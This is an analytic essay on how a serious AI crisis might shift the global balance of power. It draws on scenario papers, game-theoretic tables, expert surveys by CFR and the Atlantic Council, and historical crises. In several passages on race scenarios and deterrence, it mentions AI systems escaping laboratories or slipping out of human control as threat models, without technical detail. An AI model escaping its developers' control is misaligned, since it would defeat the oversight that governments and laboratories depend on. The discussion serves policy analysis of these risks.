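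In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer gives the example of SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites kept Ukraine online after the 2022 invasion. He writes that Elon Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian naval forces, and that even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner disagrees in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, pointing out that Beijing prevented TikTok's sale to an American firm and that Washington restricted chip exports even though this hurt Apple and Intel. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had to accept European rules for running it. Bremmer has since moved some way towards this view. He now describes a fusion of state and company power in the United States and firm party control of companies in China, which leaves few companies that act as powers independently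 of a state.

One test of the technopolar claim is whether, in a crisis, a frontier AI company could do anything that no state could forbid.

Anthropic could not keep selling its best model abroad against the wishes of its home government, which stopped it within a day. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive didn't order a general shutdown, but the company chose one because it couldn't reliably check every user's nationality. To a bank in Tokyo, the shutdown would have looked like an American company exercising power over Japan, though the decision began in Washington.

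A company has more room to refuse work for its own government, as Anthropic did when it would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk". On 27 August 2026 a federal judge in California permanently blocked that designation as unlawful retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can now remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

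So Anthropic could refuse, though it would lose a customer. After a disaster, it might not have that choice. The Pentagon's chief had already proposed compelling the company to supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry in the name of national defence. A president would be more likely to do this if ports were out of action, and a legal challenge might not bring quick relief, since the courts took six months to reach their first final ruling on the designation.

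States have the least control over acts that nobody can undo. A company could publish a model's weights in an afternoon, and its government could jail the executives but not recover the copies. The company could also destroy or alter the logs of what its system did. Investigators may have no other way to establish the cause of the crisis, so one company could keep governments disputing it for years.

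AI companies have the power to damage an international order but not to run one. A company that tried to govern would still need police to guard its data centres, courts to enforce its contracts and a reliable electricity supply. In a fragmented world, AI companies would therefore probably sell protection mainly where a working state still protected them.

### A passing stage or a lasting order

Fear can also drive governments closer together. The European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the June cut-off was a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment" in which European countries would invest jointly in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts tied to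 data centre investments and backed by credible trade threats. Kutyniok's plan could create another centre of power, while Röttger's would bind Europe and the United States more closely. Neither would leave Europe on its own without rules, although ministers in the middle of a disaster might be less measured than these researchers.

Isolation also harms the country that imposes it. Washington intended to keep two models from foreigners but cut off Americans too, because both groups used the same service. Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents, chips cross several borders before anyone installs them, and programmers everywhere build on the same free software. Other countries can also retaliate. In Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, the political scientist Henry Farrell summarises his and Abraham Newman's argument that the United States is no longer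 the only power with chokepoints to exploit. China's hold on rare earths is the clearest example.

These costs would restrain governments most in the first years after a crisis. Each threat to cut supplies gives the other side a reason to build its own cables and factories, and once it has paid for them, it loses less by staying apart.

The June controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, but even this small episode left some restrictions behind. Mythos 5 became available again only to a limited number of vetted American organisations. The first months after a real AI crisis would probably look fragmented whatever happened later, because governments would have to act before they had agreed on anything.

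The response to the next serious incident, after governments have had some years to negotiate, would be a better test of whether the fragmentation was temporary than a count of restored links. Two hostile blocs can trade very little with each other and still keep order among their own members, and states can resume trade without agreeing on any rules for AI. Suppose investigators trace the incident to a laboratory whose government denies responsibility. If that government admits inspectors or pays compensation because of a rule it has accepted, the fragmentation was temporary. If a stronger state forces it to comply, a bloc or a regional empire has taken over. If it refuses and nobody can punish it, the disorder has probably become lasting.

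## One dominant power, or an agreed halt

Besides two blocs, several powers or disorder, a major AI crisis could lead to a single dominant state. That state could write the rules and punish any government that broke them, which nobody can do in a fragmented order. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a move from anarchy, in which no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. Governments could also agree to stop building frontier AI after the crisis, whereas in the scenarios of two blocs, several powers or disorder, someone continues.

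### Whether one power already dominates

In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Multipolar Delusion*, the Indian foreign policy scholar C. Raja Mohan (2026) disputes the common belief that the world has become multipolar. According to IP Quarterly's *The Wider View*, he considers the United States the only power able to shape the international system, even as it sheds some of the duties that came with that position. If he is right, a crisis could end with one dominant power simply because the United States kept the position it already has.

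Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made a similar case in 2023. A reply, *The End of the American Era*, accepts that the United States is still the strongest country but argues that Brooks and Wohlforth's own indicators of power point away from unipolarity. Part of this dispute is about how strong a state must be to count as dominant. The United States can be far stronger than any other country and still be unable to force China to do much, because China could destroy American cities. In a stronger sense, dominance means that one state could defeat or disarm every rival with losses it would accept. No state can do that today, and forecasts about AI and dominance mostly concern this stronger kind.

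### How a crisis could put one state on top

A crisis could cripple the leader's rivals, but only if the damage were enormous and one-sided. In the invented example used earlier, five states hold 45, 40, 5, 5 and 5 percent of power. If an AI disaster halved the second state's power and harmed nobody else, the effective number of powers would fall only from 2.7 to about 2.6, and the injured state would still have its nuclear weapons.

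A crisis is more likely to lead to one dominant power through fear. A government whose ports have just stopped working may decide it will be safe only if it gets a much better AI system before anyone else does and uses it to stop others from getting one.

RAND's "The New '90s" describes what success in such a rush might look like, though no disaster starts it. In this scenario, Washington takes direct control of AI, while China creates AGI late and ends up years behind in using it. Pavel and colleagues suggest this could happen because export controls keep China short of compute, tight security at American laboratories prevents theft, or foreign researchers fail to find another technical route. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which adds to military power. Washington then decides which countries get access.

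For this to happen, the United States must keep AGI under control, rely far less on foreign suppliers than it does now, and prevent the technology from undermining its own government. An escape from an American laboratory would make the first condition harder to meet. Pavel and colleagues, discussing another scenario, also doubt whether being first brings a lasting advantage, since a fast follower might get the same benefits.

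"Authoritarian Advantage", their scenario in which China dominates, comes closer to depicting a crippled rival, but the damage is gradual. China uses AI widely within its borders and sells surveillance technology and infrastructure abroad, while disinformation, unemployment and unrest keep the United States preoccupied with problems at home.

### A race with three endings

The most explicit argument that one country would become dominant is in AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). The paper assumes that governments fail to set up international mechanisms capable of preventing dangerous AI, and concentrates on the case in which AI automates the main bottlenecks of AI research. In that case, everything of strategic importance then depends on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The leading country's AI produces a better successor sooner, so the country's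 lead grows until it becomes an overwhelming military advantage.

Each superpower can see this coming, so each races. The one that falls behind may realise it has a last chance to attack the leader's programme before the gap becomes permanent. The race can end in three ways: one superpower dominates for good, a trailing one strikes and starts a major war, or somebody loses control of the AI and humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over the future.

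Middle powers have little influence over any of this. The paper notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding supplies, but predicts that the superpowers will develop domestic supply chains within a few years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but such a threat is all or nothing, so it is a poor response to a rival's gradual progress.

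The remaining strategy, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", is for a country to ally itself with one superpower. For the strategy to succeed, the superpower must win the race, avoid a war, keep control of its AI, and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing obliges it to. If we invent a 50 percent chance for the first condition and 70 percent for each of the others, the strategy would succeed about 17 percent of the time.

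*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it self-defeating. An AI powerful enough to subdue a nuclear rival would give that rival reason to go to war to prevent it, and would be very dangerous if it escaped.

### If the lead doesn't compound

Even if AI speeds up AI research, a leader's advantage won't necessarily grow. Suppose the leader's AI scores 1.2 on an invented capability scale and its rival's scores 1. Whether that gap widens depends on how strongly greater capability speeds up further progress.

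| Speed of progress | Leader's ratio when the rival reaches 2 | When it reaches 4 | When it reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Proportional to capability | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Proportional to capability squared | 1.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 |

In the middle row, AI speeds up AI research and both countries improve exponentially, but the leader stays the same number of months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, a ratio of 1.2 is a lead of about one month, which is little time to disarm a nuclear power. The leader pulls further and further ahead only in the bottom row, and shortages of chips and electricity would slow that growth at some point. The table leaves out theft and copying, which would help the rival in every row.

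So the prediction of permanent dominance holds only with strong compounding or a very long initial lead. The predictions of the other two endings partly hold without either. A trailing state may attack because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is about to lose for good. Frelinger and Mueller likewise see the expectation of an enduring first-mover advantage as the driver of an all-out race. And an AI system can escape from a laboratory that is only a week ahead.

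*AI Scenarios* says it can't forecast in detail a world where AI progress levels off early, but it expects that world to have its own dangers, including weapons that break nuclear deterrence and mass unemployment that concentrates power in a few hands. All of this is deduction from assumptions, and CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) points out that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

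### Would rivals let anyone win?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang say they think a bid for dominance would fail because rivals would sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that seemed close to a monopoly on superintelligence would have to expect interference, and this expectation would deter it from trying.

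People have considered preventive action before. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These precedents suggest that leaders think about such attacks, but they are weaker evidence that leaders carry them out.

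In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney assumes the United States is ahead of China and divides the argument into three conditions. The conditions are that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 percent likely), that China then does enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent), and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these figures, which are one analyst's judgement, gives about a 25 percent chance that all three conditions hold. Even then, American AI would be delayed by six months or more, and Delaney treats whether the stand-off would last as a separate question.

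Critics have attacked each condition. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe each other's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. The threshold for action is also unclear. Unlike a nuclear strike, the automation of AI research happens gradually, so a leader could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney answers that vague threats deter too. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the risk still makes Russia more careful. China might also hold back from attacking because it feared American retaliation, or because it expected to catch up anyway.

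Critics also question whether the proposal is legitimate. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an assessment for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and the threat is self-defence. That reply is reasonable if the leader is seeking dominance, but its rivals may have to guess whether it is. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

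An AI crisis would make deterrence by sabotage more dangerous. Once governments expect sabotage, an accident at an American laboratory looks like a Chinese attack. Sabotage can also pass for an accident, in which case it may deter nobody.

### A bottle that leaks

In RAND's "The Corked Bottle", a treaty replaces the threat of sabotage. Washington and Beijing sign it after a large AI malfunction, then secretly skirt it. The accident makes them more cautious about what they build, but they remain rivals. Inspections are patchy, so each side looks for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or unexplained economic growth. Both militaries want to use AGI but can't test it well enough to trust it. Each government keeps considering whether to break the treaty openly. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, stable for the moment but always close to collapse.

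In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the rivalry more stable.

A halt would also tend to keep countries in the AI ranking they held when they signed. If governments could keep using the systems they already had, the country with the best models and the most chips would stay ahead. The second-ranked country might reject the treaty for that reason, unless it was more worried about AI itself than about staying behind.

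### When stopping pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. It finds that one could do so when the harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy.

A simplified game between two states, with invented numbers, shows what a crisis could change. A state scores 100 if it wins the race, −100 if its rival wins, and −400 if either state's AI escapes control. Each project has the same independent chance of an escape. If both states build and no AI escapes, each is equally likely to win. If both stop, each scores 0.

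| Chance of an escape per project | Value of building if the rival stops | If the rival builds: value of building, of stopping | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +50 | −76, −130 | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 22% | −10 | −157, −166 | Do what the rival does |
| 30% | −50 | −204, −190 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

In the first row, a promise to stop is unreliable because each side gains by breaking it. In the second, each side prefers to stop only if it is confident that the other has stopped too, so the outcome depends on inspections. In the third, each would stop whatever the other did. Governments act on the risk they perceive, so a disaster could move them from one row to the next. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Root, 2026), similarly concludes that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions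 for cooperation.

An agreed halt, however, requires both governments to be frightened. If a disaster persuades Washington that the risk is 30 percent while Beijing still believes it is 10 percent, Washington stops while Beijing keeps building, which could give Beijing the lead.

### Whether governments could still do it

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether they would still have the means to restrain AI if they did share it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, so the paper comes from one side of the debate. Both sides can still use its list of requirements.

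Under Barnett's plan, states would ban any training run above a set amount of compute. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as factories produce them. They would also restrict research that would let people build dangerous AI with less compute, and check each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models, so states would give up much less by agreeing.

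The plan focuses on training because the use of trained models is much harder to police. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away the option of restraint. Four are reversible, six are difficult to reverse, and five are almost impossible to. The reversible ones are mostly political, such as states refusing inspections, nobody enforcing the rules, or AI companies gaining too much influence. The almost irreversible ones are technical, such as better algorithms and the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

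A crisis would mainly affect the political conditions for a halt. It could persuade a president to accept inspectors within a week, but it couldn't erase knowledge of existing algorithms. If the disaster comes late enough, governments may become willing to halt AI development only after they have lost the ability to do so.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability by an estimated 3 to 60 times a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 after two years at the slow rate and 28 at the fast rate. Inspectors could not realistically find every group of 28 chips, so the plan restricts research as well as hardware. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, which might work while few people can advance the frontier but would achieve little once AI does the research.

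Verification has a precedent in the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. AI chips inside secret military facilities would be harder to monitor. As a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of their existing AI too.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would also be frightened enough to act against violators, in extreme cases by force. But leaders might fear nuclear war more than AI. Against a nuclear-armed violator, the treaty would depend on much the same threat as MAIM, with the same doubts about whether anyone would carry it out.

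A halt would be harder to agree on if more powers had to join. At present the United States and China could plausibly strike a deal and each bring in its allies. If frontier AI spreads, more governments will have to agree, and if the world becomes more multipolar, fewer of them will follow either country. If each necessary party has an independent 90 percent chance of joining and complying, the agreement holds 81 percent of the time with two parties and 53 percent with six.

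States that don't build frontier AI would give up little in a halt, and it would spare them the Vassal's Wager. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a sequel to the AI Scenarios paper, argues that most of them have an interest in acting together to prevent superintelligence. Their hold on the supply chain would give them some means of doing so while it lasted.

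### The crisis that leads to each outcome

A halt is most plausible if a loss of control hurts or frightens both superpowers, both trace it to the AI itself, and training still needs huge data centres at the time. If ordinary software failed in a power grid, governments would more likely regulate power grids. If someone misused an open-weight model, governments might ban such releases but let their own laboratories continue, since each government can believe that its own people are careful.

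Dominance by one power becomes more likely when a crisis harms or frightens some states more than others and one state is already well ahead. A military clash also makes it more likely. Barnett expects that an open conflict between the United States and China would rule out negotiations about AI and increase the pressure to build more advanced systems, because either side might hope for a decisive advantage.

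How a government responds to an AI crisis could depend on the size of its lead. Suppose a system escapes from an American laboratory. If the laboratory is one month ahead of its Chinese rivals, the United States has little to gain by rushing and would lose little by stopping. If it is two years ahead and its engineers think they know how to fix the fault, the president may prefer to fix it and keep developing the system.

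## What experts expect a serious AI accident to do

In CFR's 2026 survey, most experts expected a serious AI accident to leave fewer actors able to build frontier AI and to make the major countries' AI rules more coherent. Both changes point towards Regulated Bipolarity, the world in CFR's matrix where two or three builders work under common, enforced rules. The survey is the most direct evidence of how experts think an accident would change world order, but it supports Regulated Bipolarity less strongly than it first seems to.

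### Who answered, and what CFR asked

Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, which CFR collected from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Of these, 237 covered every section and 119 covered only the first two. The accident question was in the second section, so it has about 120 more answers than the later policy questions.

CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. Brandt and Segal say they wanted the expectations of experts, not a representative sample of the public. The respondents don't represent all experts either, since most people who study AI or foreign policy belong to neither group.

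Respondents first placed the world of 2035 on CFR's two sliders, for capability and governance. They then rated how far each of the seven events would shift those estimates if it happened within three years.

CFR asked about "a serious AI-related accident or security incident with international repercussions", which covers more than an AI crisis. One respondent may have imagined a blackout across Europe, and another the theft of an unreleased model, which might never be brought to a president's attention.

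### The 2035 they expect

More than 80 percent of respondents scored governance coherence below 50, and 52 percent scored it below 30. The mean was 32 and the median 29. These scores follow the coding in CFR's published results, where a high number means coherent rules or concentrated capability. The malware example uses the reverse coding.

On capability, 46 percent of respondents expect concentration and 54 percent expect diffusion. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60, so an average would describe an outcome few of them expect. Brandt and Segal say the 54 percent expect dozens of builders, but "dozens" was the label at the far end of the slider, so some of these respondents may have had ten or fifteen in mind.

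These figures limit how many people can expect each of CFR's four worlds. At least 34 percent must expect Fragmented Multipolarity, because 80 plus 54 exceeds 100 by 34. By the same arithmetic, at least 26 percent must expect Contested Hegemony. Fewer than 20 percent can expect either of the worlds with coherent rules.

Three quarters of respondents expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over states, and almost 70 percent think AI labs and large technology firms will gain more than other nonstate actors. Wealth may also spread less widely than capability. In their summary article, Brandt and Segal report that 68 percent expect the productivity gains from AI to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors.

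### What an accident would change

| Event within three years | Effect on who can build frontier AI | Effect on AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident | Over 60% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
| US-China conflict | 53% expect concentration | 53% expect more fragmentation |
| Binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration | Over 70% expect more coherence |
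| Nationalisation of a leading lab | Over 60% expect concentration | – |
| Open-source release that matches the frontier | Over 65% expect diffusion | – |
| Shared computing among Global South states | Over 65% expect diffusion | – |
| Large protests against AI | 22% expect concentration, 25% diffusion, 54% little effect | 44% expect more coherence, 35% little effect |

Only 9 percent of the experts think an accident would have little effect on governance. That leaves at most about a fifth who expect it to make the rules more fragmented, as would happen if governments blamed each other for the disaster.

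Surprisingly, an accident falls in the same range as a treaty. A binding treaty is itself a set of common rules, so it makes governance more coherent almost by definition, whereas an accident only gives governments a reason to write such rules. Most respondents evidently think governments would write them, but the questionnaire did not cover their reasons.

It also didn't ask why an accident would concentrate capability. Governments might ban the release of powerful open-weight models, or new safety requirements might cost more than small developers can pay. The difference matters for polarity because a ban would hurt countries that rely on downloads, whereas expensive requirements could also eliminate smaller American firms and leave the number of leading countries unchanged.

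### From two majorities to one world

The published majorities don't show that most experts expect an accident to lead to both concentration and coherence. CFR put both ratings in the same required question, so the two majorities should come from the same group of respondents. If 60 percent of that group expect concentration and 70 percent expect coherence, at least 30 percent must expect both. The share would be about 42 percent if the two answers were unrelated, and it could be about 60 percent if nearly everyone who expects concentration also expects coherence.

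Even those who expect both may not expect Regulated Bipolarity, because a shift towards coherence can stop well short of it. A respondent who starts at the median of 29 has to move more than 21 points to pass the midpoint of 50. In the malware example, matching bans without inspections added 15 points, which would bring this respondent only to 44. Bans with inspections added 30, which would bring the respondent to 59.

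Respondents could distinguish a strong shift from a weaker one. Brandt and Segal report, for example, that 5 percent thought protests would strongly concentrate capability. For an accident, they give only the direction of the shift in their text. Even a "strong" shift has no fixed size, so one person might mean 10 points by it and another 40.

A hypothetical example with five experts shows how far the majorities can be from the outcome. The experts' coherence scores average 32 before the accident, the same average as in the survey.

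| Expert | Concentration, before and after | Coherence, before and after | World before | World after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 35 | 15, 30 | Fragmented Multipolarity | Fragmented Multipolarity |
| B | 85, 90 | 25, 40 | Contested Hegemony | Contested Hegemony |
| C | 30, 45 | 30, 45 | Fragmented Multipolarity | Fragmented Multipolarity |
| D | 25, 25 | 42, 57 | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
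| E | 80, 80 | 48, 38 | Contested Hegemony | Contested Hegemony |

Three of the five expect the accident to concentrate capability, and four expect it to make the rules more coherent. This is close to CFR's result. Average coherence rises from 32 to 42. But none of the five forecasts ends in Regulated Bipolarity, and four end in the same world they started in.

CFR's results are compatible with both small and large shifts in experts' expectations, so they support the modest claim that most experts think an accident would make AI rules less fragmented than they would otherwise be.

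### When an accident becomes a confrontation

Experts expect a conflict between the United States and China to concentrate capability, as an accident would, but to have the opposite effect on rules. Brandt and Segal suggest that both governments would invest more in AI and guard their advances more closely. They also think a conflict would prevent the two from reaching an agreement. Together, these effects would lead towards Contested Hegemony, but only 53 percent of experts expect each one, and as few as 6 percent may expect both.

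The questionnaire treats an accident and a conflict as separate events, but a real crisis could be both. The port disaster, whose cause is disputed and which Washington blames on Beijing, starts as an accident. After a week of accusations and naval alerts, it would also count as a conflict, because CFR's definition includes an "acute crisis" between the two countries as well as fighting. Nobody asked the experts about this combination, and they expected accidents and conflicts to have opposite effects on rules.

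This lends some support to the view that blame matters more than damage. After the same blackout, experts could predict common rules if both governments treated it as a technical failure, but rival rules if they treated it as an attack.

Respondents also had little chance to see how a government reacts when an AI model alarms it. The US government ordered foreign users cut off from Anthropic's newest models on 12 June, four days before the survey closed, when most respondents had probably already answered. Experts who had seen this happen might have been less confident that fear leads to common rules.

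### "The most likely trigger for change"

The experts were asked what a serious accident would do if it happened, not how likely one was. Brandt and Segal's summary therefore misstates the result when it reports that over 70 percent of them consider such an accident "the most likely trigger for change".

A respondent might think that a serious accident had a 2 percent chance of happening by 2029 and a binding treaty had a 30 percent chance. That person could still be among the 70 percent who answered that an accident would make the rules much more coherent. The published text also doesn't show that an accident would have the largest effect, since a treaty scored above 70 percent too.

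Brandt and Segal then suggest that the situation will worsen before it improves. They could be right, but their argument requires either that an accident is likely or that governments won't agree on rules without one, and the survey doesn't show either.

When asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035, the largest group of experts chose a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. That agreement could follow an accident or come about without one.

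The summary also overstates what respondents said about poorer countries. It reports that 64 percent think the Global South needs a fundamental change in how AI is built before it can benefit. The questionnaire asked for the single most likely route if new paths to development emerge, and the option closest to the summary's claim was that AI becomes cheap and widely accessible. Respondents could choose that option without thinking it was the only route.

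CFR asked respondents to rank the four worlds from most stabilising to most destabilising, with stability defined by the likelihood of great-power conflict, crisis and systemic disruption. Brandt and Segal discuss the survey but don't report the ranking, so it's unclear from the published text whether experts would consider the world safer after an accident pushed it towards Regulated Bipolarity.

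### Whose expectations these are

About two thirds of respondents answered the optional questions about themselves. Of those who gave a location, 84 percent were in North America. Only 3 percent, about seven people, were in East Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes China, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia. The survey therefore includes hardly anyone who works in China, even though whether rules become more coherent after an accident depends heavily on what the Chinese government does.

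On a five-point scale, 73 percent of respondents rated their knowledge of international relations at 4 or 5, but only 39 percent rated their knowledge of technical developments in AI that highly. Their views on governance may therefore deserve more weight than their views on who will be able to build frontier models, because that question depends partly on a technical dispute about scaling.

The respondents also skewed old, and expectations about AI capability vary sharply with age. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or over and 1 percent were under 35.

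| Age | Respondents | Share expecting concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 35–49 | 65 | 61% |
| 50–64 | 64 | 53% |
| 65 and over | 95 | 32% |

The overall majority expecting diffusion comes entirely from the oldest group. Among the 129 respondents aged 35 to 64, about 57 percent expect concentration. Brandt and Segal don't explain the gap, which may reflect something other than age, such as how closely people work with AI. They also don't break down the accident question by age. The difference could matter there, because someone who expects dozens of builders would have to believe that an accident could drive most of them out, a much larger change than someone who already expects two or three would have to predict.

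### The Atlantic Council's survey for 2036

In another large survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), only 7 percent of respondents expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036, and 4 percent expected China to be. Around nine in ten expected the two countries to compete, either in a world of two blocs or in one with several centres of power. None of the ten main findings concerns an AI crisis, so the survey can serve as a baseline for one but not as evidence of its effects.

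The Atlantic Council ran the survey from 14 November to 5 December 2025. Its 447 respondents came from 72 countries, a wider range than CFR's, although 231 were US citizens, according to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026). About three quarters of all respondents were men, and a similar share were over 50.

Expectations about leadership depend on the kind of power:

| Leading power in 2036 | United States | China |
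|---|---|---|
| Military | Nearly 75% | – |
| Economic | 33% | 58% |
| Technological innovation | 47% | 44% |
| Diplomatic influence | 38% | 33% |

An AI accident that discredited American technology would therefore hurt the United States in a field where these experts already see it as barely ahead. It would have little effect on American military leadership unless it spread into military systems or the wider economy.

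Two of the Atlantic Council's own economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, think the majority is very likely wrong about China's economy. They calculate that China would overtake the United States in nominal output in 2041 if 2025 growth rates continued. They suggest that the experts are repeating the conventional wisdom from before the pandemic, when forecasters expected China to grow faster. If hundreds of experts can be out of date about economic growth, which is measured every quarter, their expectations about an unprecedented AI accident deserve even more caution.

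In the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), three quarters of respondents expected a multipolar world and 47 percent expected a world largely divided into US-aligned and China-aligned blocs. If everyone answered both questions, at least 22 percent expected both, which suggests that many experts consider the two outcomes compatible. They may have pictured several strong states that each lean towards Washington or Beijing.

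Expectations also differ by region, which is a reason to worry about CFR's North American sample. In the 2036 survey, 76 percent of respondents from the Global South expected China to be the leading economic power, compared with 54 percent of everyone else. Sixty percent of Global South respondents expected the United States to keep its military lead, compared with 76 percent of the rest. More than half of the Global South respondents came from Latin America and the Caribbean, so their answers are weak evidence of opinion in Africa or Asia.

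Aylward and colleagues have figures that bear on the other danger CFR asked about, an acute crisis between the United States and China. Seventy percent of their respondents believe that China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, which would almost certainly cause such a crisis, and more than 40 percent expect another world war. These are shares of experts, not probabilities, and CFR's question covered three years instead of ten. CFR's respondents expect a US-China crisis to fragment AI rules. Neither survey's published findings include the share of experts who expect a serious AI accident.

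## Whether past crises changed the balance of power

Past crises offer a rough check on the experts' expectations. The Cuban missile crisis, Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 all forced governments to respond at the highest level but did not end in a great war, and an AI crisis might follow the same pattern.

### New orders or faster trends

Scholars disagree about whether such shocks create new orders or only speed up changes already under way. In *War and Change in World Politics*, Gilpin (1981) attributed changes of order to uneven growth. In Monteiro's summary of the theory, technology and production spread, some states then grow faster than others, and the new great powers upset the existing order. Gilpin (1988) traced the idea of hegemonic war, a war over who leads the system, to Thucydides' account of Athens and Sparta.

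Ikenberry's *After Victory* examines how the winners acted in the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and after the Cold War. It concludes that powerful states try to build stable cooperation, and that the result depends on how well they can commit themselves and restrain their own power. Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* doubts the part of this theory that relies on "binding institutions" such as NATO. A disaster without a war produces neither a defeated rival nor a victor with power to spare. For example, an AI crisis that closed ports in a dozen countries would leave armies, alliances and UN vetoes unchanged.

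Others give disasters more weight. According to *The Pandemic and Political Order* in Foreign Affairs, the Great Depression spurred fascism and the Second World War, but also the New Deal and eventually decolonisation. *How the World Will Look After the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Allen, Burns and colleagues, March 2020) likened the pandemic to the fall of the Berlin Wall.

Haass (2020), then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, disagreed in *The Pandemic Will Accelerate History Rather Than Reshape It*. He argued that waning American leadership, faltering cooperation and great-power discord all predated the virus and would become more prominent after it. He thought the years after the First World War were a better precedent than those after the Second, because no country now has the standing that the United States had in 1945. Nye (2020) also disagreed in *No, Coronavirus Will Not Change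 the Global Order*, and expected the United States to remain the most powerful country.

In *The Song Remains the Same*, Drezner proposes a test that also applies to other shocks. A change counts as transformative only if it would have been unlikely without the shock. Some scholars, for example, blame the instability of the 1920s and 1930s on the influenza that Woodrow Wilson caught during the Paris peace talks. Drezner answers that a healthy Wilson would probably have been just as stubborn with his opponents in the Senate, who kept the United States out of the League of Nations.

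Drezner also accepts that acceleration can transform the system if it makes a trend irreversible. Haass could therefore be right about the pandemic, and a different crisis could still speed up a trend enough to create a new order.

Shocks other than war have changed the balance of power before. Yellow fever killed more than 70 percent of the French soldiers who caught it in Haiti, and Napoleon then gave up his plans for North America and sold Louisiana to the United States. However, Drezner finds that since Napoleon's time, power has shifted rapidly only after great-power wars and the collapse of communism.

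### Cuba, 1962

Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union were the two superpowers, and the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Twelve days after President Kennedy saw the pictures, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, the United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take its own missiles out of Turkey.

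The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline on 20 June 1963. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

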